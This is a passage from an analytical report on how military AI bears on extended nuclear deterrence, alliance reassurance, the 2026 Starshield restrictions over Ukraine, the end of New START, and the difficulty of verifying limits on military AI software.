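Allies are adopting military AI at different speeds. The Japan Times (2024) reported that some US allies were already struggling to keep up when the Biden administration told the Pentagon to move faster. Lin-Greenberg compares the problem to NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, when many members had few precision-guided weapons and little training in using them, so a handful of countries carried out most of the campaign. Cost is one obstacle and public opinion is another. In one survey he cites, 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. A government facing that much opposition might refuse to let US forces use such weapons from its territory.

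This gap could make the president less willing to use American missiles to defend an ally, if Americans came to feel they were doing all the fighting, but it does not affect whether the missiles would survive or launch. It also matters more directly in South Korea, because it and the United States are combining conventional and nuclear operations. Sohn describes plans for South Korean reconnaissance, precision weapons and air defences to support American nuclear missions. Those forces would be much less useful if they could not exchange data with American software.

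Sharing data also has risks. An ally may use it for its own purposes. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to strike Kurdish forces in Syria. Enemies could also corrupt the data held by the ally with the weakest security, which could damage software that the whole alliance uses. Still, allies share sensitive data when the need is clear enough. Since December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea have exchanged warning data on North Korean missile launches in real time. An ally can check shared warning data against its own radars, which probably reassures it more than access to a finished assessment would.

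### Drawn in or kept out

Political scientists use "abandonment" for a state's fear that its ally will not help it, and "entrapment" for its fear of being dragged into an ally's war. Steps that reduce one fear often increase the other. A guarantor, the nuclear state that makes the promise, can reassure an ally by promising unconditional support, but the ally may then take bigger risks.

An ally's autonomous weapons could also start a conflict that draws in its guarantor, without anyone choosing to start it. Suppose South Korean drones patrol near the border, authorized to attack any missile launcher that appears to be preparing to fire. The software mistakes a training exercise for a real launch, and the drones destroy three launchers, one of them nuclear. North Korean law requires immediate nuclear retaliation if an attack endangers the command system, and the country's leaders might think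 the strike was the start of such an attack. Washington would then have minutes to decide whether to stand by an ally that had started the fighting by accident.

This example is invented, and no autonomous weapon is known to have drawn a guarantor into a war. In the closest real case, Ukrainian drones, some with AI guidance, hit Russia's nuclear bombers in June 2025, and Russia retaliated against Ukraine, not the countries that armed it. But Ukraine had no treaty ally bound to respond. A guarantor worried about entrapment could ask for a say over where an ally's autonomous weapons may attack and whether they may fire without approval. The ally might see that as a sign that the guarantor wanted to avoid honoring its commitment.

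An adversary could also use AI to keep the guarantor out of the war altogether. In surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz, British MPs and members of the public were somewhat more willing to abandon Estonia when Russia had automated its nuclear threat. This result is hard to put into the model because the surveys asked about sending conventional forces, and an American president who would send troops to Estonia might still refuse to use nuclear weapons there.

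Ordinary nuclear threats already influence what allies do. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The Project Syndicate essay notes that the West kept arming Ukraine but was slow to provide long-range missiles and modern aircraft. An automated threat might add to this caution, though threats from human leaders had already caused a good deal of it.

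### Ukraine and Starshield

Allies increasingly depend on American companies for the satellites, computing and software that their forces use in war. Ukraine's experience in late 2026 shows what can happen when that access changes, but it is only an analogy, because Ukraine has no nuclear guarantee and the service is a communications network rather than AI.

Ukraine flies many of its medium-range drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. On the night of 14 October, drones flying faster than about 160 kilometres an hour lost their connection and crashed. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* says that SpaceX first told Ukrainian officers the cause was a technical error. Service partly recovered later in October, but the speed limit returned over Russian-occupied territory in November. It was still in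 place on 27 November, according to military sources in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

Accounts conflict over who ordered the limits on Starshield for Ukraine. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* says that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, ordered the first limits and that President Trump then asked him to restore the service. A US government source told Hindustan Times that the October decision bypassed the Pentagon, which runs the contract, and followed no presidential order. Musk said in October that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use Starlink for attacks, but in November he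 said he had no control over Starshield. SpaceX denied in November that anything had changed, according to UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage for Ukraine* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government could not direct a private company.

These accounts could be partly compatible. A former American official suggested that Musk acted with the explicit or implicit understanding of the president. Ukraine had no way to find out who had decided. If a link failed during a war, an ally might likewise not know whether the cause was a fault, a company's policy or a guarantor that had changed its mind. An enemy could also disrupt the link and let the ally blame Washington.

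The October limits seem to have hurt Ukraine's air defences less than its attacks on Russian supply lines, where units lost many drones and cancelled some missions. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77 per cent to about 74 per cent during the limits, according to Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026), though other things may also have changed in those ten days. Ukraine also found ways around the limits, such as relaying signals from drone to drone, and destroyed part of the Crimean bridge on 17 November without using Starlink.

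Musk's earlier limits were more closely connected to nuclear weapons. In autumn 2022 SpaceX restricted coverage around Crimea, around the time Ukraine was trying to attack Russian naval bases there. Some people involved thought he feared a nuclear confrontation. A senior American official at the time said Musk had become convinced it was his job to prevent a third world war. If they were right, Russia's nuclear threats influenced the owner of a company that Ukraine's forces relied on, even though Ukraine's main weapons suppliers kept supporting it.

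American nuclear orders travel over the government's own links, so a similar restriction by a supplier would not stop a launch. It could still endanger an ally by disrupting the conventional fighting beforehand and by raising doubts about American intentions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 tries to stop suppliers from switching off AI that US forces depend on, but an ally that buys the same software might not be protected.

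*Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that Musk's limits on Starlink have left militaries scrambling for other systems. Poland pays about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, and its foreign minister criticised Musk for mixing business with politics. The European Union plans a network of 348 satellites, but launches only start in 2029, according to International Business Times' *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. 444's *Elzárhatják a demokraták a SpaceX pénzcsapját* (2026) reports that the Democrat who will chair the US House intelligence committee from January has written that it cannot fund government systems that the government does not fully control.

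Letting a drone steer itself is a quicker way to reduce its dependence on a satellite link, and some of the drones that hit Russia's bombers in 2025 reportedly steered themselves. An ally worried about losing the link therefore has a reason to buy weapons that are more autonomous, which would also give its guarantor less control over how a war starts.

### Conventional weapons as a partial substitute

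Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that favours a smaller US role abroad, distinguishes two ways to deter an attack. A state can convince the attacker that the attack would fail, or threaten to punish the attacker even if it succeeded. Drones and precision missiles can do both to some extent. Van Hooft considers the rapid spread of these weapons the most concrete result of doubts about the American guarantee. Allies in Europe and Asia are buying them partly to fill gaps in their own defences, and a few want them for strikes on an enemy's missiles.

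The model shows how this could help. Suppose an attack on an ally would gain the aggressor 1, but the ally's conventional forces would inflict a certain loss of *K*, whether or not the United States retaliated. The attacker then holds back if

*p* > (*V* − *K*) / (*V* + *C*)

If *K* is 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The president's willingness could drop below 3 per cent before deterrence failed, compared with about 5.5 per cent without the conventional forces. If *K* is 1 or more, the attack isn't worthwhile even if nobody expects nuclear retaliation.

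The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that the loss can be very large. Ukraine said that 54,400 Russians were killed or severely wounded in a single month of autumn 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that Western intelligence estimates were close to that figure. Medium-range drones contributed by cutting off fuel, food and ammunition to the front. How much of this came from AI is unclear, since pilots still steered many of the drones and the campaign relied on Starshield. Russia had kept fighting for more than four years by then, so it evidently valued its aims more than a model with *V* = 1 would imply.

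Conventional weapons are a weaker answer to nuclear blackmail. If Russia threatened to destroy a city unless Poland surrendered territory, a thousand accurate conventional missiles could hurt Russia badly but could not do comparable damage. Van Hooft warns that conventional weapons also add to the risks of entanglement, since many share equipment with nuclear forces. If several allies can strike an enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy has to guess what each one intends, and it has less time to do so if software helps the allies find targets faster.

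### Why allies doubted in 2025 and 2026

None of these effects explains much of the allies' recent alarm. Van Hooft, Hersman and Sohn each describe why allies have lost confidence in the United States, and none of them mentions AI as a cause. They write about nuclear policy and may have overlooked AI, but the causes they do describe are obvious.

Van Hooft's list of the second Trump administration's actions includes ending aid to Ukraine, imposing tariffs on allies, announcing that it intended to acquire Greenland by any means necessary, and attacking Iran without telling allies first. The administration then criticised allies for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf and threatened to leave NATO. HCSS's *Shields and Spears* (2026) describes a new security strategy centred on the homeland and the western hemisphere that leaves Europe "in the cold". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and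 Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November, and that smaller countries feared the three would divide the world into spheres of influence.

Analysts differ on how the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 words the nuclear promise to allies. Sohn says that it omits the term "extended deterrence", while Creedon finds a brief reference to extended nuclear deterrence in NATO. Van Hooft says that the strategy maintains the nuclear promise to Europe. Both readings may be right if the document promises the protection without using the usual term. The strategy is clearer that allies should lead conventional defence. But the nuclear promise would be less believable with fewer American soldiers in the way of an attack.

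Some of the doubt predates this administration and would outlast it. Europeans began to doubt the American guarantee after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and showed that its missiles could reach American cities. North Korea's long-range missiles now raise the same doubt in South Korea. Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, emphasizes that the United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time with conventional forces that could not win two wars. It might then have to abandon one region or rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. She recommends that allies supply more of the conventional forces and that Britain or France perhaps add nuclear systems in Europe.

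### The French offer

In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy he called forward deterrence. France will enlarge its nuclear arsenal, hold exercises with allies and combine its nuclear forces more closely with conventional precision weapons. Creedon reports that France could also temporarily deploy parts of its strategic air force to allied countries. France and Britain had signed the Northwood agreement in July 2025, under which British officials attended a French nuclear air exercise for the first time.

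A French guarantee might be more believable than an American one because France is in Europe and could not stay out of a major war there so easily. But French presidents have always kept the final decision to themselves, so Poland or Germany would still depend on a president its voters did not elect. France could also do less damage than the United States. If the attacker would lose 9 instead of 19 from retaliation, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.10. With equally reliable forces, a French president would have to be about 11 per cent likely to retaliate to deter an attack, twice the American figure.

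AI-assisted tracking would also matter more to a French guarantee than to an American one. France has four missile submarines and lacks the hundreds of land-based missiles that make the American arsenal so hard to destroy at once. Britain also has four missile submarines, has capped its stockpile at 260 warheads, and relies on American-built Trident missiles. If Europe replaced the American guarantee with French and British ones, it would reduce its political risk but become more exposed to a breakthrough in tracking.

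### South Korea and Japan

South Koreans have discussed acquiring nuclear weapons more openly than any other US ally. Sohn partly explains this with a distinction drawn by former Pentagon official Brad Roberts. American officials judge whether their forces are sufficient to deter North Korea, while South Koreans also ask whether the US guarantee satisfies them. Bomber flights and submarine visits calm people for a while after each North Korean test but do not give Seoul any more control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

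Hersman expects that if South Korea built a bomb, it would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would face sanctions on its export-dependent economy. It would probably also lose a nuclear power export business worth more than $20 billion a year, and its own reactors, which supply nearly a third of its electricity, would suffer major disruption. President Lee Jae Myung strongly prefers the American guarantee. Hersman thinks an independent arsenal is possible under a successor in 2030 or later, especially if the treaty collapses.

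The United States has helped South Korea move somewhat closer to that option. At a summit in Gyeongju in October 2025, it endorsed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and committed to support civil uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. These are not nuclear weapons, but Hersman warns that North Korea would be tempted to strike the new facilities before Seoul had any nuclear forces to retaliate with. Better software for finding and hitting such targets would increase that temptation.

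Japan has its own debate about nuclear weapons, and Hersman expects any visible weakening of the American guarantee to Seoul to unsettle Tokyo too. Van Hooft doubts that several allies will race to build a bomb, because other countries would probably detect the attempt. He expects more of them to prepare quietly. The long-range conventional missiles that allies buy to depend less on American nuclear forces could also shorten the path to a nuclear arsenal, since a country that later built warheads would already be close to having the means to deliver them.

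### Russia's promises

Russia also has allies to reassure. Its 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use if a conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Belarus, and Creedon reports that Russia has again deployed nuclear weapons there. The last Soviet nuclear weapons had left Belarus by the end of 1996. Russia had long criticised NATO for keeping American bombs in countries without nuclear weapons of their own. In a 2024 treaty, Russia and North Korea promised each other military help by all available means if either was invaded. The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and North Korea can make its own nuclear threats.

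Belarus borders Russia and hosts Russian troops, so Russia's stake in it is easy to believe. It is much less obvious that Putin would risk a nuclear attack on Moscow to defend North Korea. In Belarus, NATO planners also have to deal with Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles. Software that recognises an Iskander from the air cannot identify which kind it is carrying.

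## Treaties that limit nuclear weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The treaty had allowed American inspectors to count the warheads on a Russian missile in person, which satellites cannot do. AI seems to have had no part in the treaty's end, but it could make a successor harder to agree on and perhaps easier to check.

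### What New START counted

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. From February 2018, the treaty required each side to stay within three limits, explained in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The table compares these limits with the numbers the two governments declared in September 2022.

| What the treaty counted | Ceiling | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
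| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,420 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 540 | 659 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 |

The third ceiling stopped either side from keeping hundreds of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. Within the ceilings, each side could choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers.

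New START's warhead count was accurate for missiles but not for bombers. The treaty counted the warheads on board each missile, whereas an earlier treaty had assigned a fixed number to each missile type. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it might carry 16 to 20. Both sides normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so an inspector would have found none on the aircraft to count. The treaty also left out warheads in storage and tactical weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield.

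To check the numbers, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On an inspection at such a base, the inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but each warhead needed its own cover, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

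Inspecting only ten missiles a year still makes large-scale cheating risky. If a state overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors picked ten at random each year, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year and an 88 per cent chance within two. A state that overloaded only one missile in a hundred would probably escape notice, but it would gain very few warheads. Real inspections were somewhat weaker, because some of the ten inspections each year were at bomber bases.

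### How the treaty ended

Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the US State Department announced that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, and on 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and future talks to include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States stopped in response. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*.

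Russia more or less kept to the limits, as far as American intelligence could tell. The State Department found no large-scale breach, though it reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead ceiling for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it at times.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's ceilings for one more year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, complained that New START left out Russia's tactical weapons, which outnumber America's. According to RFE/RL, he also said that because China was expanding its arsenal, a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate". Perry World House names the war in Ukraine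 and American worries about China as key obstacles to extending the treaty.

None of these accounts gives AI as a cause. The Federation of American Scientists mentions it only as something both countries may spend more on now that the treaty has ended. Secret studies of AI-assisted tracking may have made planners on either side want more warheads, but there is no public evidence of this. Missile defence had a more visible role. Putin's offer depended on the United States avoiding steps that Russia thought would upset the nuclear balance, including expanding its missile defences, which the United States was already planning to do with Golden Dome.

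There was some restraint after the treaty expired, at least at first. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the ceilings for as long as the United States did. Axios reported that the two sides had discussed an informal six-month understanding. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. In *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, the Polish defence site Portal Obronny reports that Trump has rejected an offer from Putin to keep the ceilings while negotiators worked on a new agreement. It is unconfirmed whether both countries were still under the old limits in December.

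The United States and Russia could each exceed the limits fairly soon. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load bombers with up to 800 weapons within days or weeks. Over many months it could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, and over several years about 400 to its land-based missiles. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. A satellite might show unusual activity at a base, but without inspections neither side can count the warheads inside the other's missiles.

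### Two diplomatic disappointments

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is still in force. It commits the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to pursue disarmament talks. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their civil nuclear facilities. Members usually meet every five years to review progress and try to agree on a final document by consensus.

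The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail to reach consensus. Its president gave up on an eight-page draft (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) and did not say who had blocked it (Lederer, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). The immediate cause was apparently a dispute between the United States and Iran over references to Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States insisted on including (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). Chatham House also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament (*Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus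 Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists AI among the growing threats that delegates faced, but AI did not cause the split between them.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits and no date for talks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

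The precedents are not encouraging. The five nuclear powers used the same sentence about nuclear war in a statement in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. They have held talks since 2010 without measurable results for arms control, according to Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, cited by Portal Obronny. Still, China has long refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals, so its agreement to discuss nuclear risks with both rivals is a small change in its position.

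### Why AI can make a low ceiling feel unsafe

If a government needs *S* warheads to survive a first strike and expects to lose a fraction *L* of its force, it needs a total of

*N* = *S* / (1 − *L*)

The table shows the result for a government that wants 50 surviving warheads.

| Share lost in a first strike | Warheads needed | Survivors from 400 | Survivors from 1,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 80 | 310 |
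| 90% | 500 | 40 | 155 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 20 | about 78 |
| 98% | 2,500 | 8 | 31 |

If an attack destroys 80 per cent of the defender's warheads, a ceiling of 400 leaves comfortably enough. At 95 per cent it leaves far too few, though the old New START ceiling still leaves enough. As the attacker's tracking improves, the defender must add more warheads to offset each further improvement. A rise in losses from 80 to 90 per cent requires 250 more warheads, but a rise from 95 to 98 per cent requires 1,500 more.

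The government has to act on its own estimate of *L*, which may be wrong. If it fears a 95 per cent loss when the true figure is 80 per cent, it will refuse a ceiling that would have been safe, and it may build four times as many warheads as it needs. Its rival then sees 1,000 warheads and has to estimate how much of its own force it could lose to them.

However, the table treats *L* as fixed, and a treaty also limits the attacker. If both sides have the 400 warheads a treaty allows, each on its own missile in a separate place, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying one missile, an attacker that fires all its warheads destroys 320 missiles and leaves 80. To destroy about 95 per cent, it would have to fire two warheads at each missile, or 800, which the treaty forbids. A low ceiling on both sides therefore provides some protection by itself.

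AI could remove that protection in two ways. Better tracking could raise the chance that a single warhead succeeds from 80 to 95 per cent, so 400 warheads would be enough. Or the attacker could use conventional missiles or drones for its second shot. Nuclear treaties do not count most of these weapons. New START counted conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, but not conventional cruise missiles on submarines converted to carry them.

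How a state spreads out its warheads also matters. If it puts its 400 warheads on 100 missiles, the attacker can fire two warheads at each missile and still have 200 in reserve. With the same 80 per cent chance for each shot, only about four missiles survive, carrying 16 warheads. A treaty that encouraged single-warhead missiles in many places would therefore hold up better against improved tracking than one that only capped the total number of warheads. Such a force would cost more, however, because each missile needs its own launcher and crew.

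China is closest to the case in the table. It has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures that Portal Obronny cites. If China froze its arsenal at that level, it would have 120 warheads left after an 80 per cent loss but only 30 after a 95 per cent loss. China refused numerical limits long before anyone worried about AI, mainly because its rivals have so many more weapons. Fear of AI-assisted tracking gives it another reason to refuse.

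### The precedent of the ABM Treaty

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with missile defence. If a defence stops a fraction *D* of the warheads that survive a first strike, the force needed to deliver *S* warheads becomes

*N* = *S* / ((1 − *L*)(1 − *D*))

A state that needs 250 warheads when it expects to lose 80 per cent of them needs 500 if the enemy can also intercept half of the rest. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by limiting defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which they later cut to one site. They signed a first agreement limiting offensive missiles on the same day. Because the treaty kept the share of warheads each side could intercept (*D*) close to zero, neither side needed more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

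By the same logic, states could keep *L* low by limiting the technology that finds missiles. But the ABM Treaty dealt with systems that were large and slow to build. A missile-tracking radar can be the size of an office block, and the United States spotted an illegal one at Krasnoyarsk by satellite in 1983, years before the Soviet Union could have finished it. A better program for recognizing missile trucks might be ready in months, and satellites could not detect it.

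The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also suggests that a threat to a state's ability to retaliate does not automatically end limits on offensive weapons. The Soviet Union had said that an American withdrawal from the treaty would justify leaving the first START treaty. When the United States withdrew in 2002, Russia stayed in START and negotiated another agreement. Russia could wait because it had thousands of warheads and the American defence was tiny. A state with a few hundred warheads might be less willing to wait.

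### Why software is hard to limit

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used physics to check a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The treaty still allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each one emitted. Experts from either side could repeat the measurement and get the same answer.

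AI has no comparable test. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that experts in general would accept. Even a good test would not solve the whole problem, because a program's owner could replace it the day after an inspection. Deleting a program in front of witnesses, unlike destroying a missile, also does not prove that it is gone, since someone may have kept a copy.

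The same model can also serve many purposes. Software that recognizes objects in satellite images can count lorries at a border, find survivors after a flood or look for missile launchers. A ban on the software would prevent all these uses. If a treaty banned only the search for launchers, compliance would depend on what an analyst typed or which images he loaded. Private companies develop much of the technology, and governments don't control them as they controlled the makers of warheads.

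Perry World House thinks people often overstate these obstacles. Because much of the technology is commercial, the standards and methods for testing it are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. This seems right for rules about how armed forces test their systems. It is less helpful for a limit on tracking, because a state that broke a promise not to hunt for its rival's missiles would do so using secret data.

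### Transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for such difficulties. A state will accept limits only if it can see that its rival is complying, but the access that reveals compliance may also reveal where the rival's weapons are or how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency is enough to catch cheating but not enough to help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman find that this tradeoff undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

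New START's designers found a level of inspection that let each side check the other's missiles without learning much else. Both sides already knew where the silos were, so inspecting one revealed little, and covers over the warheads hid their design. Submarines could stay hidden at sea because inspectors counted their missiles in port.

AI could change both how much access a state needs to catch cheating and how much it can safely allow. Better analysis of satellite images reduces the access needed, which makes agreement easier. But it also lets an attacker do more with whatever it learns. An inspector who photographs a missile truck from every side is also collecting training data for software that recognizes it. A record of which trucks left their garrison on which days might have been harmless in 1991, but it might now help a program predict where they go. Portal Obronny attributes this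 kind of concern to China, which relies on secrecy to protect a fairly small force and sees openness as giving targeting data to an enemy.

There may be no level of inspection for military software that both sides would accept. To check that a tracking program cannot find missile trucks, inspectors would need to test it on images of missile trucks. If the test revealed what the program missed, the inspectors' government could build decoys that exploit those gaps. If the program's owner restricted the test to prevent this, the inspectors could not be sure that they had tested the real program.

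### Limits on what satellites can see

A treaty could limit the equipment that military AI needs rather than the software itself. Radar satellites are a good test case because other states can track every large satellite in orbit. If each satellite passes over a given region twice a day, a fleet of 12 gives one pass an hour on average, and a missile truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 40 kilometres away by the next pass. With 120 satellites, the average gap is six minutes, and the truck can travel only four kilometres between passes. A limit on satellites would still be useful if the software kept improving, because better software can find more in each image but cannot produce an image when no satellite is overhead.

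Radar satellites are hard to limit because they are also useful to shipping companies and farmers, and private firms sell their images. A ceiling on military satellites alone would be easy to evade, and companies would strongly oppose a ceiling on all radar satellites. Drones could also watch an area between satellite passes. Limits work less well at sea, because underwater drones are small and satellites can't detect them once they dive. Interceptors in silos, however, are still about as easy to count as they were in 1972.

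A simpler option is to limit launchers again. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China might voluntarily keep to New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the ceiling without giving anything up, but the ceiling would hardly restrain it and would not limit the number of warheads on each missile. If tracking improves, though, China is less likely to feel unsafe under a ceiling that leaves it room to grow.

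The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal called Cooperative Technical Means for checking such a limit without inspectors. States would use their own or commercial satellites to count one another's launchers and bombers. To reduce the danger to mobile missiles, they could agree on a time to bring the trucks that carry them into the open, so that a rival could count the trucks without learning their later positions. But the trucks would be vulnerable while in the open. Bringing out the trucks from one randomly chosen base at a time would keep the rest of the force hidden but make the total less certain.

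### AI as a help to inspectors

Verification is a much easier job for AI than targeting, because inspectors have more time. Suppose that software has a 5 per cent chance each week of spotting a particular illegal launcher in satellite images. That would be almost useless to an attacker, who needs to know where the launcher is at the moment of the strike. An inspector who keeps looking for a year has a 93 per cent chance of spotting it at least once. The inspector also has to know that the launcher is not a permitted one, and unique identifiers or a simultaneous count of all launchers would help to establish this. AI could therefore become good enough to check a treaty long before it was good enough to guide a disarming strike.

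False alarms also do less harm in customs screening than in early-warning systems. If ten of 100,000 shipments contain parts for a secret nuclear programme, and software catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of innocent shipments, it will flag about 1,000 innocent shipments and nine or ten that contain such parts. Over 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, which would be disastrous in an early-warning system. Customs investigators would waste some time on innocent shipments, but they would have only about 1,000 to check instead of 100,000.

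Several organizations already use AI to help verify treaties, according to Allison and Herzog. The body that monitors nuclear testing uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining data on ground vibrations, sound in the air and the sea, and radioactive particles. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, is applying it to remote monitoring. AI can also search hours of surveillance video from a nuclear plant for unusual events, and intelligence agencies use it to look for illegal purchases in trade and financial records. Drawing on a roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists support for verification among the lower-risk nuclear uses of AI.

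Published data on how well these tools perform in real inspections are hard to find. The clearest figures for a related task come from the test on air-defence sites in China, but a state hiding a violation would avoid building anything so easy to recognize.

AI can also help a government hide a nuclear weapons programme. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could replace some of the expertise needed to design a weapon, or help a government build a programme with a smaller footprint. They think detection still has the advantage, but that it tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, while commercial AI improves all the time. Inspectors may also wait years to use promising software because of secrecy, national objections or the need to validate it. Allison and Herzog's simulations of this race start with detection at 50 and concealment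 at 20 on an invented scale, so the results illustrate their argument rather than forecast what will happen.

### Evidence that a rival can dispute

Detecting a violation is useful only if others believe the finding. When the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead ceiling in 2024, it relied on classified sources it could not publish, and Russia could deny the claim. Rivals would have even more reason than allies to dismiss a finding by software they could not inspect.

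Satellite images have become less persuasive because AI can now produce convincing fakes. Suppose a neutral government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and then sees an image of extra launchers. Such an image would turn up 80 per cent of the time if the state were cheating. If the government thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance of seeing one when the state is innocent, through error or forgery, it should now be about 82 per cent sure of cheating. If forgeries are so common that it puts this chance at 20 per cent, it should be only about 31 per cent sure. The accuser knows where its image came from and may remain certain, so the two could disagree even if both reason well. A guilty state can exploit the same doubt by calling a genuine image a fake.

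Images from several unrelated companies would help, particularly if each company recorded a digital fingerprint of each picture when it was taken, so that others could detect later changes. The parties could also agree in advance on software to analyse the images, and each run it separately. But a state with its own copy could test disguises until one worked, so some of the analysis would have to stay secret.

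The most convincing way to resolve a dispute over a shape in an image is to send an inspector, who can usually tell within minutes whether it is a launcher, a decoy or a fuel truck. But the Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's bases any time soon.

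## Pledges of human control and crisis channels

If the nuclear powers will not let inspectors onto one another's bases, they are even less likely to let them examine the software in their command posts. So far they have dealt with AI in nuclear command by promising to keep humans in control and setting up channels for talking when something goes wrong. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, they have not agreed on any definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

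### What each state has promised

The table gives the main pledges and the part of the process that each one covers.

| State or body | Date | What humans must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever AI its forces use | Policy statement |
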